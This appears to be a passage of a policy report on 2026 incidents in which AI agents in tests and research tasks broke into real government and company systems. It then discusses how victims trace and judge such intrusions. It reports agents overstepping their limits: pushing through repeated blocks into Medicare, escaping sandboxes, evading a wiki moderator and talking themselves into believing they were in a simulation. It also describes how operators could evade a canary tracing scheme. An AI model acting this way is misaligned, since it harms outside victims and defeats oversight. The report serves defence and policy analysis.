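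In *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and for its handling of them. It also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The newspaper calls the case the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

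Transluce, an AI research laboratory, found other attempts by searching the records of public web services for traces of agents. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates three attempted hacks: on the University of New Mexico on 25–26 May, on the data provider Data USA on 28 May, and on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20–21 June. The paper links at least some of the activity in these records to OpenAI. It places the attempt on the institute after the Medicare break-in, whereas Information Age places it before, perhaps because the agents tried twice.

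A week later the same group published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which describes more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, including one crude, failed attempt to get past its filters. The requests fit a question, from a public benchmark for web research, about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils reported as victims of racial bullying. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the requests.

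The Canadian evidence is weaker. Someone's agents sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada in May and June, apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of the requests carried attack code. The methods match those of OpenAI's agents at about the same time, but Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the requests to the company.

They also list aggressive probing, short of hacking, of the websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and agencies in five American states. They found no case in their data of an agent obtaining anything that was not already public. OpenAI's disclosure of 25 September was narrower. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the company acknowledged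 visits to two SEC websites and to Census Bureau data, and said it had found no use of SEC credentials and no sign of a compromise there. The Department of Education told them it had found no impact on its website or databases. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the American incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge.

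The New York Times, which Willison quotes, reported in October that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

Agents have therefore touched systems of the Australian and American national governments, several American states, and very probably the Canadian national government. An agent is known to have obtained non-public data only in Australia. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, quote Albanese as saying that there were no "broader compromises" to the country's network, although early reports had suggested worse and the headline on Hollingworth's story mentioned three other Australian systems that might be compromised. None of these governments is a rival of the United States,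 where both developers are based. This may be partly luck, since an agent looking for Chinese or Russian statistics would presumably have gone to Chinese or Russian websites.

### The cases side by side

| Agent and tester | Task | Whom it reached | Stopped by itself? | Who noticed | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7, with Irregular | Hacking test | A company with the fictional target's name | No | Anthropic, in its July review | Victims contacted 27 July, public 30 July; earliest Anthropic cases from April |
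| Anthropic's Mythos 5, with Irregular | Hacking test | 15 systems, including a security company's | No | PyPI's systems caught the package; Anthropic found the rest | As above |
| Anthropic's research model, with Irregular | Hacking test | One company | Yes | Anthropic | As above |
| OpenAI model, with Irregular | Hacking test | A real website | Unclear | Unclear | Public in early August |
| Meta's Muse Spark, with Irregular | Hacking test | One company | Unclear | Unclear | Public 5 August, after a press report |
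| Google's Gemini, with Irregular | Hacking test | Three companies | Yes, each time | Unclear; Google knew in July | Public in September, four months after the event |
| Mostly Mythos 5, UK institute | Hacking test | Open-source maintainers and others | No, in the worst case | An outsider and the institute | About a week |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare | Research on medical spending | Services Australia | No | OpenAI, by 12 August | Agency told after 83 days, public after 96 |
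| Agents linked to OpenAI, Education Department | Apparently a question about schools | A US federal website | Attempt failed | Transluce | Department told after 100 days |
| Anthropic agents, visa forms | Unclear | US State Department | Unclear | Unclear | Public in October |

Anthropic took months to notice its intrusions, then told the victims within days. Google and OpenAI each had information for weeks before sharing it. Slow disclosure is more dangerous to relations between developer and victim than slow detection. If Services Australia had found the intruder on its own in late August and traced it to OpenAI, the company would have first given the innocent explanation in response to an accusation. It would then have had to explain why it had kept quiet about what it already knew.

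### Mistaken intrusions and knowing intrusions

Some of these agents were mistaken about where they were. The developer had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they attacked real companies as if the companies were part of it. Others had good reason to know that the target was real, or that it was outside their task, and continued anyway. This report calls the first kind mistaken intrusions and the second kind knowing intrusions. "Knowing" describes what an agent wrote or how it behaved, and is not a claim about machine minds.

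Google's three cases and the one involving Anthropic's research model were clear mistakes, since the agents stopped when they discovered that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 began its intrusion by mistake but then continued knowingly. The agent in the Medicare case didn't have that excuse, because nobody had told it that the web was simulated and it had been blocked repeatedly before it got in. The agents in the Hugging Face case belong in the same category, because some of them wrote that the attack was probably outside their scope.

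Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to classify. On PyPI it suspected that its actions were real, correctly stated what would follow if they were, and then found reasons to believe the more convenient alternative, that it was in a simulation. Anthropic treats this as a false belief but says the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. In the British tests, the institute could not say how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. If models can persuade themselves that they are in a simulation whenever a task requires it, that belief is a rather weak excuse for an intrusion.

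The difference matters to a victim first because it affects whether the intruder can be persuaded to stop. An agent that is mistaken may stop if it learns that the system is real, so a plain notice on the server might help. Hugging Face has put one in its security file, half in jest, advising agents told to find vulnerabilities there to get their high score from a public benchmark instead. An agent that knows the system is real may treat the defender as another obstacle. In June, when OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages on a dormant German wiki, a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order. According to Willison's timeline, the agents noticed the order and made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Nothing of value was at stake on the wiki, and The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* reports that such activity was closer to spam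 than to hacking. A defender at a ministry who saw the same adaptation in a sensitive system would reasonably conclude that a determined opponent was behind it.

The developer's promise that it won't happen again is also more credible after a mistaken intrusion, because closing the connection and checking that it is closed before each test removes most of the problem. After a knowing intrusion, the developer may have no good answer when the victim asks why the same model wouldn't do it again the next time a website refuses it.

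The two kinds of case also differ in what the developer can prove. If the agent was mistaken, the developer can produce instructions, written before anything went wrong, that said there was no internet access. If the agent acted knowingly, the developer can show that the task was harmless but has to concede that the agent met a barrier and went through it. A friendly government will probably accept this, but a suspicious one might find it hard to believe that a serious company would run such an agent, and look for another explanation. When the victim discovers the intrusion, it cannot tell which kind it is, because the traces of stolen credentials look the same in both.

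### Whether these were configuration errors

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's values. Its models did what the test asked, but acted on false information. They used basic techniques, pursued no goal of their own and left the test environment through a connection that was already open. The safeguards on its commercial models would have blocked the behaviour. On this view, careless testing caused the year's incidents, and better checks would prevent similar ones.

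The argument is strong for much of the list. Eight of the break-ins described above, three each by Anthropic's and Google's models and one each by OpenAI's and Meta's, happened in tests involving a single firm, Irregular. If its environments had been sealed, six of the table's ten rows would be missing. Willison makes a similar point about the British tests, calling it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets.

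That explanation does not cover the research agents. Nobody had asked the Medicare agent to hack anything, and its job required access to websites, so its break-in cannot be blamed on a false simulation. In March, Irregular itself had reported an experiment in which agents with no offensive instructions attacked the systems they were working on. Such an experiment can show only that agents are capable of this behaviour, not how often it would occur in ordinary work. But the Medicare break-in came later and looks very much like the same behaviour outside the laboratory.

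A test's configuration decides whether an agent can reach an outside system, but the model's training has a good deal to do with what the agent does once it gets there. In the misconfigured tests, Opus 4.7 and the research model were both wrongly told that they had no connection, and both found out that a target was real, but only the research model stopped. Anthropic finds it somewhat reassuring that this was the newest of its three models, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Google's agents also stopped.

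Another possible defense is that unfinished models behave worse than the products the public will use. Willison suggests that developers teach models restraint late in training, though he admits he knows little about how that training works. OpenAI did say that the Australian intrusions happened during internal training and evaluation. This is reassuring to customers but doesn't help the victims, whose systems the unfinished models intruded on.

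### How common such intrusions are

Two of the sources give enough data to calculate a rate. Anthropic reported six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and the British institute reported 19 instances in 122 attempts, or roughly one in six. The institute had given its agents internet access and counted unsanctioned actions that failed, whereas Anthropic counted only runs that gained unauthorised access to someone's systems. Neither figure is a useful estimate of how often agents in general intrude on strangers.

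The rest of the list contains only incidents that someone chose to publish or failed to keep secret. Google's cases became public because a newspaper asked about them. Outside researchers revealed the traces at the Department of Education and a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public registry for the Ruby language. A developer that never searches its records has nothing to disclose and looks safer than Anthropic, which searched and found three cases. Every developer in the table is American, which may reflect who was testing such models or only who was answering questions about the testing. A military laboratory would be unlikely to publish at all.

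Victims have not supplied the missing information, because so few of them noticed the intrusions. The outside researchers could see only activity that passed through services that keep public records, and Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the activity it found. Satter and Seetharaman report that Sydney Von Arx, whose group first found the messages on the German wiki, had counted credible traces of agents on 23 more sites. "We have no idea how much is out there," she said.

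The known cases are therefore a minimum, although some are very minor. OpenAI told Huamani and Burke that a notice to an affected organisation does not necessarily mean a security incident occurred, and visiting public census data is hardly an intrusion.

The list doesn't show whether intrusions are becoming more common either. Most of the dated events happened between March and July, but most of the disclosures came between late July and October, so anyone counting news stories would have seen a surge in September made up of intrusions from several months earlier. OpenAI says that since the Medicare breach it has added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if a model uses the internet in ways it should not. If that works, the number of intrusions should fall, but outsiders would not know yet because disclosure lags by three months or more.

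## Tracing an intrusion to its source

In the 2026 cases, victims mostly learned whose agent had entered their systems from the developer or an outside researcher. A victim that hears from neither has to identify the source on its own. Governments and security companies have been tracing intrusions for decades, but nearly all of the intruders were human.

### How investigators work

The influential paper *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as gradually reducing uncertainty on three levels, each with its own questions and specialists. Rid and Buchanan reject the common view that investigators either solve a case or fail.

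On the technical level, analysts ask how the intrusion happened. They usually start from an indicator of compromise, a trace such as a known malicious address, a suspicious file or a familiar pattern of behaviour. They then reconstruct how the intruder got in, which commands it gave and what it took. On the operational level, they ask what sort of operation this was and what sort of group could have run it. They consider how much skill and preparation it needed, whether an insider helped and what was happening politically, and they form competing hypotheses. On the strategic level, senior analysts and leaders ask who is responsible, why they did it and what it means. They are also expected to challenge their own staff's conclusions, and when the stakes are high a second team may repeat the whole investigation.

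Investigators can also start from the political context, since a crisis may suggest a suspect before anyone has opened a log. Their conclusions tend to become less certain as they move from technical questions to strategic ones. They can establish from log files how an intruder got in, but they have to rely on hypothesis and judgement to explain its motive. Rid and Buchanan warn that more technical detail does not necessarily make the strategic answer more certain.

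Rid and Buchanan treat communication as part of attribution. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without offering evidence of a link. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers and specified what they had allegedly stolen, from whom, and when. Rid and Buchanan prefer the second approach, because details make an accusation credible and let other experts improve on it. They also want investigators to state how confident they are. Britain's cyber agency did so in 2020, when it blamed Russian military intelligence for attacks on the Olympics "with high confidence", according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*.

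Publishing a description of an unintended intrusion can also help identify its source. A developer that has lost track of its agents may recognise them in the description, especially if it lists the accounts and network names the victim has found.

Many intrusions are never traced to their source. The effort a victim puts into attribution depends heavily on the damage. Most of the 2026 intrusions did little damage, and a company that has lost little may simply fix the vulnerability.

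### Machine, organisation and state

Tracing an intrusion to its source can mean identifying a machine, an organisation or a state. The machine is the computer that sent the commands. The organisation is whoever was running the intruder, and it may have used somebody else's machine. There may also be a responsible state, which ordered the intrusion or is answerable for it under international law.

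People who learn who carried out an attack can easily assume they also know who ordered it. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators finding that a few local Shia activists attacked Saudi Aramco. The investigators might be tempted to conclude that Iran had directed them, even if the evidence did not show this. A government that traced an intruder to a company in a rival country could likewise assume, without enough evidence, that the rival government had ordered the intrusion.

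Once an intrusion has been traced to an organisation, attributing it to a state is straightforward if the organisation is part of that state's government. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's conduct whether a person or a machine carried it out. If the intrusion came from a private developer's agent, somebody would have to show that the state directed or controlled the company.

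### What the usual evidence is worth against an agent

Nayak and colleagues observe that scholars of attribution, including Rid and Buchanan, assume that a human operator directs each action. The three levels of questions still make sense without that assumption, but much of the evidence becomes stronger or weaker.

Human intruders reuse servers to save money and effort, which lets investigators connect one operation with another. A rented server leads to a provider that holds registration records, and a server the intruder owns may lead to a physical address. An agent that has accidentally left a test environment uses whatever it finds. Axios reported that in July this included other people's programs and accounts. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* describes thousands of actions spread over many short-lived sandboxes, with a control system that kept moving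 between public services. Tracing that activity would lead investigators to a series of uninvolved people. But an accidental intruder may have no reason to hide its origin, and the only clue that named OpenAI was a server's hostname.

Shared code can also connect operations. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two had rare modules in common. An AI agent, however, can write a new tool for each target or use a widely used public one. Its coding habits might reveal which model it runs on, but thousands of customers may be using that model.

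Working hours and language also lose most of their value as clues. According to the 2014 indictment, the Chinese officers' systems were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked through a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Any remaining pattern would come from the developer's staff stopping and restarting the test, and only the developer could recognise it. The security company Kaspersky connected a spying program called Careto with Spanish speakers partly through its slang, but a model can write in many languages regardless of what its operator speaks. Investigators lose little from this, because Rid and Buchanan already thought both kinds of clue were easy to fake.

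The loss of a human operator to trace is more serious. In 2014 a researcher at CrowdStrike linked the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping, found his photo albums, and recognised a Chinese army building in Shanghai from pictures in a folder marked "office". An AI agent has no photo albums to find, and any personal names it uses may be invented, as Mythos 5's were in the British tests, in which case an investigator would be looking for people who do not exist.

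Revealing mistakes have always been among the best sources of evidence, and agents make them too. A leader of the hacking group Anonymous once forgot to switch on an anonymising service before logging in to a chat system that the FBI had compromised. Agents can be careless on a larger scale. Those in the July case left their own logs where Hugging Face could retrieve them, and many of the requests to the US Department of Education carried a tag that pointed to OpenAI.

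The choice of target normally narrows the list of suspects, since stolen card numbers suggest criminals and stolen military plans suggest an intelligence service. An AI agent's target may instead depend on a benchmark question it was given. Transluce could match the Education Department requests to a benchmark because the question was public, but an investigator has to think of looking there, and a match identifies the benchmark but not who gave it to the agent.

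Some evidence that used to suggest a government is now less reliable, because AI agents can leave similar evidence. Stuxnet used four or five previously unknown vulnerabilities and required tests on scarce centrifuges, so very few states could have built it. According to OpenAI, its agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of their sandbox, which an investigator might once have taken as a sign of a well-funded team. Repeated attacks on a target that the intruder has already breached can suggest a large organisation with muddled orders, but hundreds of agents working on one company would probably look much the same. Restraint can also mislead investigators. Richard Clarke, a former American security official, thought Stuxnet felt as if Washington lawyers had supervised it, because it checked its target so carefully before doing harm. An agent trained to be careful could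 give the same impression.

The remaining evidence comes from outside the victim's network. Rid and Buchanan call the range of available sources the "aperture" and think it matters most at the strategic level. In the Moonlight Maze case, which came to light in 1998, American investigators combined forensic data with intercepts and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment, and they attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An unintended intrusion involves no plan that a spy service could intercept beforehand, though the service might overhear the developer's staff finding out afterwards. Few governments have such sources, and companies like Hugging Face have none.

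### Solar Sunrise: three weeks to find two teenagers

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified computer systems of the US Department of Defense. The National Security Archive (2023), which publishes declassified documents, describes how the case, codenamed Solar Sunrise, reached the Pentagon's top officials. At the time, Iraq was obstructing UN weapons inspectors, and the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Gulf. Some of the traffic had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The intruders had reached logistics and administrative systems that the military needed for a deployment.

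Officials asked whether Iraq was behind the intrusions. Route Fifty's *FBI suspects two teens in DOD systems attack* (1998) reported that John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called them "the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon has seen to date". The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), an 18 February memo to every field office, still described their scale and timing as a major concern while the country prepared for military operations.

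The intruders were two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, guided by an older Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenebaum. Investigators took about three weeks to identify them by collecting records from the owners of the machines that the teenagers had passed through. Harvard University handed over its logs on 13 February, and a private citizen whose computer the intruders had used saved the logs and gave them to the Air Force. Netdex, a Californian internet provider, had first alerted the FBI to the hackers, according to a Washington Post story that Route Fifty cites. When agents raided the boys' homes, they found one of them in the middle of another break-in, according to a press report that the National Security Archive holds.

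The trace led to the right machine at Emirnet, and it suggested the wrong state only because of what was in the news. Nobody had planted it as a false lead. An agent that uses the first open relay it finds could just as easily pass through a country the victim is about to go to war with. Three weeks is also a long time in a crisis, and Rid and Buchanan warn that political decisions may outpace the investigation. The 1998 investigators also had the advantage that the owners of the intermediate machines were mostly cooperative Americans.

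### Olympic Destroyer: a forged fingerprint

The misleading clues in the next case were deliberate. On 9 February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It knocked out the website, so people could not print their tickets. Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, reviewed the clues that researchers had found:

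| Clue in the malware | Suspect | Why it did not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| A file name, and a routine that wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | Lazarus, a North Korean group | Both appeared in public reports, so anyone could copy them |
| 18.5% of its code shared with a password-stealing tool | APT3, a Chinese group | The tool derives from Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
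| A function for making encryption keys | APT10, another Chinese group | Researchers knew it only from APT10, but it conflicted with the other clues |
| Its way of spreading and passing on stolen passwords | The makers of NotPetya, a destructive worm of 2017 | It lacked the exploits that NotPetya used to spread |

Talos concluded that analysts could not identify the malware's makers from the malware alone, and that organisations with intelligence sources might know more but would be the least likely to share what they knew.

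Kaspersky found a stronger clue pointing to Lazarus, then showed that it was forged. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, the Rich header, that lists the components used to build it. Security Affairs reported that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file wiper exactly matched one from Lazarus and nothing else Kaspersky had on file. Kaspersky's researchers noticed the match on 13 February but thought it too good to be true. *The devil's in the Rich header*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains how they tested it. According to the header, the wiper was made with a 1990s version of Microsoft's tools, but the wiper referred to a library that did not exist then and contained start-up code found only in the 2010 version. Someone had copied the header from a Lazarus program. The researchers also found a variant, apparently made in a hurry just after the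 attack, in which the makers had forgotten to fake the header. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) announced the finding on 9 March.

American intelligence officials had privately told reporters before the closing ceremony that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses as cover, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’*. The United States publicly charged six GRU officers on 19 October 2020, 32 months after the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* credits help from several governments as well as Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter. The indictment accuses two of the officers of working on both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. If the charges are right, the last row of the table held the genuine clue, but an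 analyst with only the malware had no good way to identify it.

A state with secret sources took about two weeks to trace the intrusion, a skilled company took a month to expose the forgery, and formal charges took more than two and a half years. No court has tested those charges. An AI agent could conceivably leave similar false clues without intending to frame anyone. Models learn from public text, which includes reports on how known groups build their malware, so an agent that needed to wipe a file might reproduce a routine it had read about.

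### Whether AI makes tracing easier

AI also helps the investigators. Rid and Buchanan write that the quality of attribution is limited by scarce skills, lack of time and the sophistication of the adversary. AI eases the first two. Hugging Face used it to work through the July logs in hours and, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) notes, to detect the intrusion. Investigators in 1998 might have reached Cloverdale sooner if they had been able to read every log on the day they received it, though they would still have had to wait for the logs.

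Reading logs faster mainly helps with the technical questions. By 16 July, Hugging Face understood well how the intruder worked but still could not identify the model. Its analysis was limited by what the logs contained, so a faster analyst could not have identified the model either.

Investigators might also be able to identify a model from its output. Researchers have developed watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a vendor builds into a model's text, and fingerprints, which identify a model from its answers to chosen questions. *Who Owns This Agent?*, by researchers at Ben-Gurion University and elsewhere, argues that both methods identify at most the model, while the victim needs to know which account was using it. Paraphrasing also destroys many watermarks.

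The objection is right about popular models but somewhat less damaging for unintended intrusions. If only one company can run a model, a victim who identifies the model knows whom to call. In July, however, most of the damage came from an unreleased prototype, and outsiders would have had no sample to compare it with. A match to an open-weight model could do harm, because anyone can run such a model. An intrusion using GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used for its own defence, would look Chinese even if the intruder was a student in Ohio.

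### A scheme for tracing agents through the vendor's logs

*Who Owns This Agent?* describes a scheme for linking an agent's actions to the account behind it. The victim can see only the actions. The vendor, the company that hosts the model, sees each request to the model and the account that sent it, but not what the agent does in the outside world. The scheme joins the two sets of records with a canary, a distinctive signal that the agent reads in one place and carries into the other.

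An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, first places a canary where the agent will read it, for instance as an odd file name in a folder. The body notes when the agent reads the canary, then sends the canary and a narrow time window to every participating vendor. Each vendor searches for the canary in sessions active in that window. If a vendor finds a match, it can warn the account holder, suspend the account, or pass the result back for a legal investigation.

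The simplest canary is a random string, such as a reference code, which the vendor can find with an exact search. When the operator was not filtering the agent's input, the researchers recovered every code they planted in conversations and in server responses during their hacking tasks. Ordinary processing can still remove a code before it reaches the model, for example when software summarises a web page, so the researchers recommend putting codes in visible text or file names.

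A malicious operator could remove or rewrite anything that looks like a code. For such cases the researchers use semantic canaries, which are properties of meaning or style, such as the purpose of a web page or the mood of a caller. A single property is too common to identify anyone, so the authority lists *n* properties, secretly picks *k*, and plants those. The vendor reports a match if it detects at least *m* of the *k* in a session. An operator who knows the list but not the selection must suppress *n* − *m* + 1 properties to be sure of escaping. With 30 properties and a threshold of three, the operator must suppress 28, but the agent needs much of that information to do its work.

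The researchers tested this with five planted properties. The figures show how many marked sessions the vendor identified, and how many unmarked ones it matched by mistake:

| Setting | No evasion | Operator rephrases all input | Operator rewrites listed properties | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
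| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

If 10,000 sessions were active in the window, a false-match rate of 3.6% would wrongly flag about 360 of them, and that rate comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. Stricter settings reduce false matches but miss more of the sessions responsible. The researchers also acknowledge that their marked web and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the detector look more accurate than it is. They tested hacking with a small model on 15 home-made exercises, which is very different from hundreds of agents working in a company's live systems.

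Unintended intrusions are easier to trace with the scheme because the developer isn't trying to hide its agent from itself, so a plain random code should be enough. The victim may not need to plant one. *Who Owns This Agent?* accepts any long string that is unique within the time window, so a file name that the intruder has already read would work. The credential match that ended the search in July worked the same way by accident. A ministry might still prefer a planted code to avoid sending its real file names to foreign companies.

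The scheme depends on the vendor to keep the logs, tie each session to an account, search the logs honestly and not tip off the operator. The authority also needs a standing relationship with each vendor, and the victim has to let the intruder read the canary before shutting it out. The agent and its operator do not need to cooperate. The scheme does not cover models that people run on their own hardware, or a vendor that colludes with the operator.

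OpenAI was both vendor and operator in July. A developer in that position would have to search the records of its own internal tests as well as its customers' accounts, and then incriminate itself by answering. OpenAI did come forward, but a laboratory in a rival country might not reply to an FBI request, and a military laboratory would be very unlikely to join the scheme. The researchers say that existing methods are good enough for individual incidents, and that they aim to handle large numbers of them. A dangerous incident between rival states would probably be a single case, and the obstacle would be that the developer has no reason to answer.

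### What a victim can establish within days

A competent victim can usually identify the last machine in the chain within days, because that machine appears in the victim's own logs. It can also work out that the intruder is an AI agent, as Hugging Face did. Identifying the machines further back requires other people's cooperation. This may take days or a few weeks if the machines' owners are in the same country and willing to help, and it may never happen if they are abroad.

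The victim may find a clue to which organisation the intrusion came from, such as a hostname or a tag in the traffic, but neither is proof by itself. Confirming the source requires the developer's logs, which connect the intruder's actions with a particular run and the people who launched it. A government can compel a developer on its own soil to produce these logs but can only ask a foreign developer for them.

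Once victims know which organisation was responsible, they can find out where it is based within minutes, and they may be tempted to assume that this also settles whether the state was involved. A government with good intelligence may be able to determine that within weeks, as the American officials did in 2018. Most victims cannot, and even the developer's logs help only partly. They can show what task the agent had, but no company's records can prove that no official was involved. In 1998 investigators cleared Iraq by finding the teenagers at their keyboards. The nearest equivalent after an unintended intrusion is the employee who started the test, and the victim can question that person only if the developer agrees.

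## Judging whether an intrusion was deliberate

Even when the victim knows whose agent broke in, it still has to judge whether the intrusion was deliberate. The developer may already have called to say it was an accident, but most of what the victim can see in its own network would look the same either way.

### What an intrusion looks like from inside the network

Governments had this difficulty with one another's hackers long before AI agents existed. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan (2017) applies the security dilemma to hacking. He argues that two states that distrust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems, even if neither wants to harm the other.

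According to a review in Lawfare, Buchanan argues that a state that wants to be able to launch a serious cyber attack has to get into the target's network in advance, and that breaking in is also useful for defence. Buchanan told Sebenius (2017) that in the 2000s the United States hacked Chinese hackers to learn how they operated, then used the information to protect its own networks. If China had discovered the intrusion, it would have had no way of knowing that its purpose was defensive.

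A third possibility is that the intruder is only spying, as many are. Buchanan's later article with Fiona Cunningham, *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), lists some hints that might separate spying from preparation for an attack. An intruder that arrived just before a crisis, or that has run small test attacks, is more worrying than one that has sat quietly for years. The kind of network matters too, since a power station's control system holds few secrets worth reading. But none of these hints is conclusive, and an intruder can change its purpose without visible sign. Some evidence suggests that the hackers who caused Ukraine's first blackout, in 2015, had started out as spies. Ash Carter, then the US defence secretary, said of a Russian intrusion that year that it "can't be good for anybody to be inside of our networks", whatever the motive.

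An accidental intruder can leave traces that suggest a hostile purpose. According to OpenAI, its agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds. They connected an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network, altered one of its private code repositories and asked to have the change merged. They also encrypted a private archive of test material, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. An experienced analyst would probably interpret the command program as preparation for a larger operation and the encrypted archive as a sign of espionage.

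Reviewers of Buchanan's book in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018) question whether such ambiguity leads to conflict. Jon Lindsay thinks that leaders who understand the dilemma can control their fear. Nina Kollars notes that a victim often cannot tell how closely a hacker is tied to a government, and may hold back for that reason. Some Chinese hackers, for example, worked for the army during office hours and for themselves in the evening. An agent that nobody directed is even further removed from any government, so Kollars's argument should apply more strongly to it, provided the victim considers that nobody may have directed it.

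Buchanan replied that what matters is how policymakers perceive an intrusion. During Moonlight Maze, the Russian espionage case of the late 1990s, the US deputy defence secretary told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". Rebecca Slayton, another reviewer, adds that officials who want larger budgets and companies that sell security have an interest in alarming interpretations. A victim is likely to ask these officials and companies for advice.

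### Why accidents look planned

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that states tend to see one another's behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. A government knows about its own mistakes, such as a warning that reached the wrong office, but sees only the results of another government's mistakes, so it tends to interpret those results as deliberate policy.

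An outsider could easily misread the warning signs that OpenAI passed over between May and early July. OpenAI says its leaders did not understand what their colleagues had seen, but a foreign intelligence service looking at the same timeline might conclude that the company had watched its agents learn to break out and decided to let them.

The agents coordinated much of their behaviour through their message board, which makes the bias worse. A victim could correctly conclude that it was facing an organised operation and then wrongly assume that people had organised it.

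*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* adds emotion to the list of causes, citing research by Rose McDermott which suggests that people surprised by a cyber operation may be more likely to judge it deliberate. Anger makes them more willing to take risks, whereas fear makes them more cautious. Specialists within a government may also regard an intrusion as routine but not be present when it alarms a minister. This gap in knowledge is probably wider with AI agents, since many of the people who know how often agents misbehave in tests work for the developers, whom the minister has little reason to trust at that moment.

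The political situation also affects the judgement. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) argues that whether cyber operations are escalatory depends on geopolitical conditions. In a crisis, each side already has fresh reasons to think the other hostile, and an intrusion seems to confirm that suspicion, as Solar Sunrise did for American officials who were already thinking about Iraq.

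### Why AI rivals would suspect theft or sabotage

An AI developer's servers hold its models' weights, which a rival would very much like to have. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without paying to train it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, estimated that China was about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model. Stolen models might let China keep up even if its own industry could not. A foreign agent that never reached the weights could therefore look like a thief whom the defenders had stopped in time.

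A rival might also want to stop a project altogether. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage one another's most ambitious AI projects. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state with sole control of it could dominate every other state, and that if the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to interfere before the project succeeded, perhaps by secretly spoiling its training runs or, as a last resort, by destroying its data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. They hope that states will hold back from racing to build superintelligence because they know that rivals would disable their projects.

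If security officials think this way, an unexplained intrusion into an AI laboratory is roughly what they would expect from a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that when other communication has failed, states can use early acts of sabotage to signal that another state has crossed a line. They also say that the threat of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can trace the sabotage. Under such a system, a laboratory that had just started a large training run might mistake a stray agent for a warning from a foreign government.

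Wildeford and Delaney criticize the theory, arguing that nuclear deterrence works because the red line is clear, the attack is visible and the victim knows who launched it, and that AI development offers none of these conditions. They ask whom a state should punish after an attack by "an autonomous swarm with no clear operator". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, with no obvious moment to strike. In an earlier critique, he and two colleagues at RAND warned that each side would study the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

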